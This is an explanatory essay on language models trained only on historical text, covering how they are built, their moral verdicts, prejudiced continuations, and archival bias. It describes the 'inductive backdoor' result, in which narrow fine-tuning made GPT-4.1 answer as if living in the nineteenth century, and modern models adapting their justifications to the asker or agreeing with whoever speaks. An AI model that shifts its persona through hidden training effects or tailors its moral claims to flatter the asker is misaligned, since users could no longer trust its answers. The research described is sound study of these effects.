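Researchers now train language models only on texts from past eras, such as the millions of printed pages left by people of the 1850s. We can ask these models for a verdict and a reason, while word embeddings show only which words writers used together. We can't ask a planter of 1850 a new question, or correct one of his facts and see whether he changes his mind. But some of the models' answers are defenses of practices that most people now condemn, so we can apply the incompetence and error diagnoses to these answers too.

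Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can have concepts or beliefs. The diagnoses are still useful here because they predict different patterns of output, and researchers can check which pattern a model shows.

### How researchers make a period model

A language model is a program that calculates which word or piece of a word (a "token") is likely to come next in a text. According to Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s*, chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude build their responses this way, one word at a time.

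Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its calculations. A computer goes through a huge amount of text and repeatedly changes the parameters slightly to raise the probability the model gives to the word that actually came next. This produces a base model, which can only continue a given text. To get a model that answers questions, developers train the base model further on sample questions and answers, a stage called instruction tuning.

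The first stage of training makes a model better at predicting its texts, whatever is in them. If many of them are sermons in favour of slavery, the model will learn to write such sermons.

A period model is a language model trained only on texts written before a chosen date. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie-1930, a period model with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose that date because older works are out of copyright in the United States. Digital Humanities Now's *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) notes that talkie learned from texts published up to the 1930 cutoff, not from that year alone.

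In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, TypewriterLM, with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth describe a workshop in Zurich on models of this kind. They also helped to build Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Researchers could put the same moral question to models with different cutoffs.

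Later text can easily get into the training data. A library may catalogue a modern edition under the date of the original, or an old book may have a new introduction. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents with anachronistic phrases, but talkie still produces some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, reports a worse failure with a model of Chinese written before 1840. For the first version, Liu dated many books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines. Under this method, the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, counted as the name of the sixth-century Liang dynasty. Liu then redated the books and cleaned the text, but still found at least four whole books that seem to have been written after 1840. Leaks like these could badly distort a study of moral views. For example, modern introductions to slave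 narratives could make a period model look more critical of slavery than people of its period were.

Instruction tuning also introduces modern influence. Levine and colleagues took their first sample answers from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to score how well talkie followed instructions, and trained talkie to give answers that scored higher. An earlier version wrote in listicles after this process, and they accept that the method makes talkie's behaviour partly anachronistic.

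Luo and colleagues were stricter, accepting a sample answer only if its words came from a passage written before 1913 or from a short list of grammatical words such as "the". But Claude Opus wrote the first thousand instructions that went with these answers, so even this model learned partly from a modern idea of what people ask.

### Moral verdicts from a 1930 model

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) collected talkie's verdicts on twelve contested subjects in *Time Machine Experiments*, including the death penalty, spanking, contraception, interracial marriage and paid work for married women. They turned questions from old opinion surveys into unfinished sentences, such as "Striking or spanking a child who misbehaves is", which the model had to complete with a one-word judgement and then a reason. They ran each sentence 25 times and chose one completion as talkie's answer, preferring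 the side it took most often. They did much the same with GPT-5.5, a modern model.

The two models gave opposing answers on ten of the twelve subjects. Talkie's answers defended the death penalty because murder is "so dreadful that it cannot be too severely punished", and spanking because it prevents the child from doing worse. They described marriage between people of different races as "unsuccessful", on the grounds that differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage. Muyart de Vouglans defended cruel punishments with similar appeals to desert and deterrence, and the claim about marriage resembles the false factual claims in defences of slavery.

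Next, 240 people in the United States and Britain each talked to one of the two models and tried to predict its answers to four of the sentences. They had up to three attempts at each, with feedback. A score of 5 meant they had predicted the right side and essentially the same reason, and 4 meant a closely related reason. Participants averaged 4.27 for talkie and 4.43 for GPT-5.5, so they could follow talkie's reasons almost as well as those of a model from their own time. But Yakura and colleagues had rejected completions that were incoherent, circular or too hard to guess, so the answers participants saw were probably more sensible than talkie's usual ones.

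Yakura and colleagues could compare talkie's verdict with an early Gallup poll on eight of the subjects, and the two agreed on five. Chance alone would have produced about four agreements. Gallup first asked these questions between 1936 and 1969, so opinion may have changed after 1930, but the comparison gives little reason to treat talkie as a survey of what people thought that year.

The conversations nevertheless changed what participants believed about the past. Before talking to talkie, they rated how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good at 5.49 out of 7 on average, and afterwards at 4.66. Among participants who talked to GPT-5.5, the average fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. Talkie's answers may have corrected too favourable a view of 1930. The choice of topics may also have lowered the ratings, since someone could be wrong about every topic discussed and still care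 a great deal about honesty. The prediction task covered only contested subjects, and participants tended to ask about race, women's rights and homosexuality, where they expected old attitudes to differ most from their own.

### Prejudice with and without a prompt

In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained three small models on Polish texts published from 1800 to 1918, most of them issues of periodicals. Kocur then prompted the two larger models with the Polish for "The Jewish question in Galicia", and both wrote something like a newspaper column. One produced a stock hostile figure of the period, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The other imitated a demographic study with made-up numbers, comparing 700,000 foreign Jews with 82,000 in the whole province.

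Hostile columns often appeared under headings like that, so a model is likely to continue one with a hostile column. Kocur therefore also gave the largest model 2,577 openings, taken from period documents, that mentioned no national, ethnic or religious group. The model brought up such a group in 320 of its continuations (12.4 per cent). Kocur read 32 of these in random order and judged 3 to be prejudiced. If the others are similar, roughly one neutral opening in a hundred leads to a prejudiced passage, though the true rate could easily be two or three times higher or lower.

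Kocur also asked five modern language models to judge a slightly different set of continuations by the same written criterion. The highest resulting rate of prejudice was more than six times the lowest. An automatic count of prejudice in old texts therefore depends heavily on the model used.

### Whose views a period model reflects

Even a perfect model of everything published in 1850 would not reflect the opinions of everyone alive then. The enslaved majority in South Carolina, for example, could publish almost nothing, so a model trained on the state's books and newspapers would learn about slavery mainly from the minority who could own slaves.

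The training data of actual period models has the same bias. Nearly 98 per cent of Luo and colleagues' text comes from books in Harvard's library. They added reports of trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, where servants and labourers gave evidence, but these make up 0.07 per cent of the text. About four fifths of Kocur's Polish text comes from one library, the Jagiellonian in Kraków, so whatever its librarians did not collect or scan is largely missing.

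A cutoff date can also remove dissent. Interviewers recorded the memories of many former American slaves in the 1930s, after talkie's cutoff. Archaeologists did not dig up Lesis's letter of complaint to his mother, written on a lead tablet, until the 1970s. Historians can use evidence about a period that was recorded or found later, but the makers of a period model have to leave it out.

Yakura and colleagues therefore describe a model like talkie as an extension of what people wrote and others preserved, and warn against treating it as a person sampled from the past. Some historians are more hostile. Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* (2026) presents talkie as a case where "knowledge extraction replaces collaboration" between historians and other fields.

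People who did publish also disagreed with one another, so a model has to represent particular writers and not just an era. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this, using 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. One question asks how important the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, as the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu might have answered in 1922. Basu credited Indians themselves, who had founded the Hindu College before Macaulay wrote his minute on Indian education. A British government report of 1882 had credited Macaulay, so a model that gave the official British view would misrepresent Basu even though the view was authentic to the period.

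Underwood and colleagues first measured how probable each model made the authentic answer compared with wrong or modern-sounding ones. Talkie's base model did best of the seven they compared. They then had models write their own answers, and another model compared these with authentic ones. Some questions asked for a new passage in a particular writer's style or a line for a fictional character. On these, talkie scored 33 and the best modern model, GPT-5.6, scored 72, while authentic answers would average about 90.

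Talkie therefore reflects the probabilities of period writing better than modern models do, but they write more convincing imitations. Underwood and colleagues found that modern models exaggerate whatever departs from today's norms, for instance by making female characters too pious. This matters for moral questions because a planter written by such a model might be cruder than Hammond, who tried to sound humane.

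### Reproducing a view, playing a character and holding a commitment

A clerk can copy out Calhoun's speech defending slavery, and an actor can deliver it with feeling, without agreeing with it. Calhoun himself repeated its claims in other settings, used them as premises and voted accordingly. A model's output can resemble the clerk's copying, the actor's performance or Calhoun's own advocacy, and a single offensive passage is not enough to tell which.

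Kocur's models come closest to the clerk, because they continue a text the way similar texts continued. If Kocur had given them the opening of a speech against antisemitism, the same models might have continued in that spirit. A researcher can test whether a model is merely reproducing such texts by changing the opening and seeing whether the view changes too.

A modern model asked to answer as a planter is playing a character, usually imperfectly. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism? (2025)* reports that showing a modern model samples of period prose did not make it write in period style. Further training on such prose made its output good enough to fool an automated judge, but human readers could still tell it from real historical text.

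A model can also take on a character that nobody asked for. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give old bird names from a nineteenth-century book by the naturalist John James Audubon. The training examples were only about birds, but afterwards the model often answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by naming the electric telegraph as a major recent invention. Training it on modern bird names did not have this effect.

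GPT-4.1 must have learned about the telegraph and other facts of nineteenth-century life during its original training, since a short list of birds could not have taught it these things. The bird names made it more likely to draw on that material. If a model altered in this way defended slavery, we could not infer that it had lost what it learned from slavery's critics, because it could be playing a character while retaining that knowledge.

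A model would have something like a commitment only if it expressed the same view across different wordings, people and roles, and if that view affected its other answers and its actions. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models (2026)* cites evidence that modern models often fail to meet this standard. One researcher uses the term "moral mimicry" to describe a model adapting its justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking.

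Talkie's verdicts are only weak evidence of commitment. Yakura and colleagues used the same wording each time they ran a sentence, so they did not test whether a verdict would change with the wording or audience. Even with identical wording, talkie's answers split between the two sides on spanking and euthanasia, so asking once about either subject would have shown only one of the views it can produce.

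### Signs of error and signs of incompetence

The signs of competence that apply to historical texts also apply to the pattern in talkie's answers, whether or not talkie has commitments. The error diagnosis fits better if a model's answers condemn bribery, betrayal and theft in ordinary cases, give recognisably moral reasons, and respond to objections. Verdicts that depend on wording irrelevant to what happened to anyone would instead favour the incompetence diagnosis.

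Talkie's reasons for its verdicts are recognisably moral. Philippa Foot would have accepted preventing a child from doing worse as a moral reason for spanking, because it connects the spanking with a benefit. But Yakura and colleagues found that talkie hardly ever gave the same reason twice, even when its verdict stayed the same, which suggests that the reasons do not produce the verdicts. This does not clearly separate talkie from people such as Hammond, who gave many reasons for his views, since people also often reach a verdict first and look for reasons afterwards.

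The wording of the prompt affected talkie's reasons in another way. When Yakura and colleagues ended a prompt with "because", talkie tended to repeat its verdict as if it were a reason, but when they ended it with "The reason is that", it gave a proper reason. A person who could explain himself only when prompted with the right phrase would seem to have a poor grasp of what he was saying. In a small language model, though, this may be a general weakness in completing sentences.

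In the free conversations, talkie's answers were closer to the historical record. Participants noticed that talkie endorsed equality in the abstract but made unequal judgements about particular groups, and often challenged it on this. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* describes similar gaps between principle and judgement in modern models as "moral hypocrisy". The gap looks like the scope restriction of a slaveholder who accepts that the innocent should not suffer but makes an exception for the people he enslaves. But talkie may also have learned its egalitarian phrases from one set of books and its racial judgements from another, without connecting them.

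The reversal test could help to tell these apart. If a period model's answer is that a more intelligent man may enslave a less intelligent one, a researcher could ask whether someone still more intelligent may enslave the first man. Any answer that dealt with the question, even by accepting the result, would favour the error diagnosis, while only repeating the original claim would favour incompetence.

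A model's agreement with an argument would be weak evidence that it responded to the reasoning, because instruction tuning can make a model inclined to agree with whoever is talking to it. The researcher should therefore also try a bad argument of the same length and tone. If the model agrees with both, it has not responded to the reasoning in either. Yakura and colleagues studied their participants and did not measure whether the challenges changed talkie's answers.

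The clearest evidence that models' moral verdicts can depend on wording comes from modern models. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs (2026)* tested whether six families of models, including GPT, Grok and DeepSeek, judged sentences as fair or unfair. Their judgements shifted when only the gender or the pronoun changed. A shift with gender could reflect something like a false belief about women, which would fit the error diagnosis. It is harder to think of a false belief that would explain why judgements of the same act differ between "I" and "they", so that result looks more like a poor grasp of fairness.

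Before calling a period model incompetent, a researcher has to rule out two simpler explanations. The first is that the model misread the question. When Yakura and colleagues first asked about a woman ending a pregnancy, talkie answered as if they meant childbirth. Kocur's largest model, asked when the Berlin Wall fell, gave the year 1896 and described a building that collapsed and killed a crown prince. The second is that a phrase in the question was missing from the model's training texts, which could explain a strange verdict on "sexual harassment". The researcher should explain the idea in words from the period and ask again, as a reformer would have had to explain it to people at the time.

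The model may also be too weak to reason well about anything. To control for this, Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" of talkie with the same design but trained it on text from today's web. The two models performed similarly on language understanding and numerical tasks, but talkie did worse overall, partly because its texts contain many scanning errors. If the twin also failed reversal tests, we should suspect the models' size or design before the moral ideas of the 1920s.

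### Argument, further training and filtering

Suppose a museum wants visitors to talk to a model trained on old texts, but does not want it to generate claims that people of different races should not marry. The museum could have someone argue with the model, train it further, or remove the texts that express this view and train a new model on the rest.

Argument is the easiest of these to try and suits the error diagnosis best. Talkie's completion about marriage between races relies on the factual claim that such marriages lack harmony. We could give talkie evidence of happy ones and prompt it again. If this evidence changed the verdict and an irrelevant fact did not, the verdict probably depended on the factual claim. If talkie kept the verdict and produced a new reason, the claim probably had little effect on the verdict. We can repeat this test on talkie as often as we like.

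But an argument normally affects a model only within that conversation, because it does not change the parameters, and the next user starts with the same model. Yakura and colleagues also kept talkie's free conversations short, partly because it loses track of a conversation more easily than large modern models do. A period model also lacks the background knowledge to check a finding from 1980, so it can only take the finding on trust.

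Further training changes a model lastingly, but it is hard to know what the model has learned. Betley and colleagues meant to change only the names a model used for birds, but it also began to answer as if it lived in a different century. Training talkie on a thousand modern moral verdicts might teach it why cruelty is wrong, or only how to imitate a modern person. To find out, researchers would have to test it on cases unlike those in the training. Either way, the training would make talkie less useful as a record of what people wrote before 1931.

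Tianyi Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, propose training models to follow moral change instead of fixing them to the values of one date. The project uses nine centuries of text and 18 historical models, with tasks such as tracking how values change and predicting how they will change next. This could help a model avoid the blind spots of our own time, but someone must decide which changes were progress. A model that learned the trend in English colonial law during the seventeenth century would have predicted harsher racial slavery. Elizabeth Anderson's proposal to look at how people came to change their minds might help with that decision, but a model would then need the petitions, testimony and arguments as well as the verdicts.

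Filtering removes the old defences of cruelty before training starts, which makes sense if one expects a model to repeat whatever it learns from. It would be difficult to do well, since Levine and colleagues missed some documents that mentioned events after 1930, and prejudice is much harder to define than a date. If the five models that judged Kocur's texts were used as filters, they would remove very different amounts of text.

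A filter could also remove much of the dissent, because critics of cruelty describe it and quote its defenders. Frederick Douglass recited the laws that punished black people with death. Lincoln restated the arguments for slavery to use them against its defenders, and Harriet Jacobs described her master's sexual abuse. A filter that searched for racist claims, violence or obscenity could easily delete all three. If it kept them and deleted only Calhoun and Hammond, the new model would learn the critics' replies without the arguments they were answering. Visitors to the museum might also leave thinking that hardly anyone had defended slavery.

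Kocur argues for leaving the texts in, because suppressing prejudiced output would make the models less valuable for historical research. For public use, Kocur recommends filtering the model's output and explaining clearly what the model is. This would suit the museum better than deleting the sources, because it would hide the prejudice from visitors while still letting historians study the unfiltered version.

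Unlike period models, general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude are trained on the writings of slavery's defenders, the abolitionists who answered them, and generations of historians who studied both. If one of these models defended slavery in its own voice, we could not explain this by a lack of objections in its training data.

A model may still fail to use what it has learned. In September 2026, Clifford's *Six AI Models, One History Question* put a deliberately loaded question about slavery and American capitalism to six general-purpose models. Four of them, including GPT-4o, presented a single interpretation as settled fact. Only the answers from the two newest, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, mentioned that historians disagree about the question's premise. That dispute was about economic history, not whether slavery was wrong. The older models had probably learned from historians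 on both sides, so more text from dissenters might not have improved their answers.
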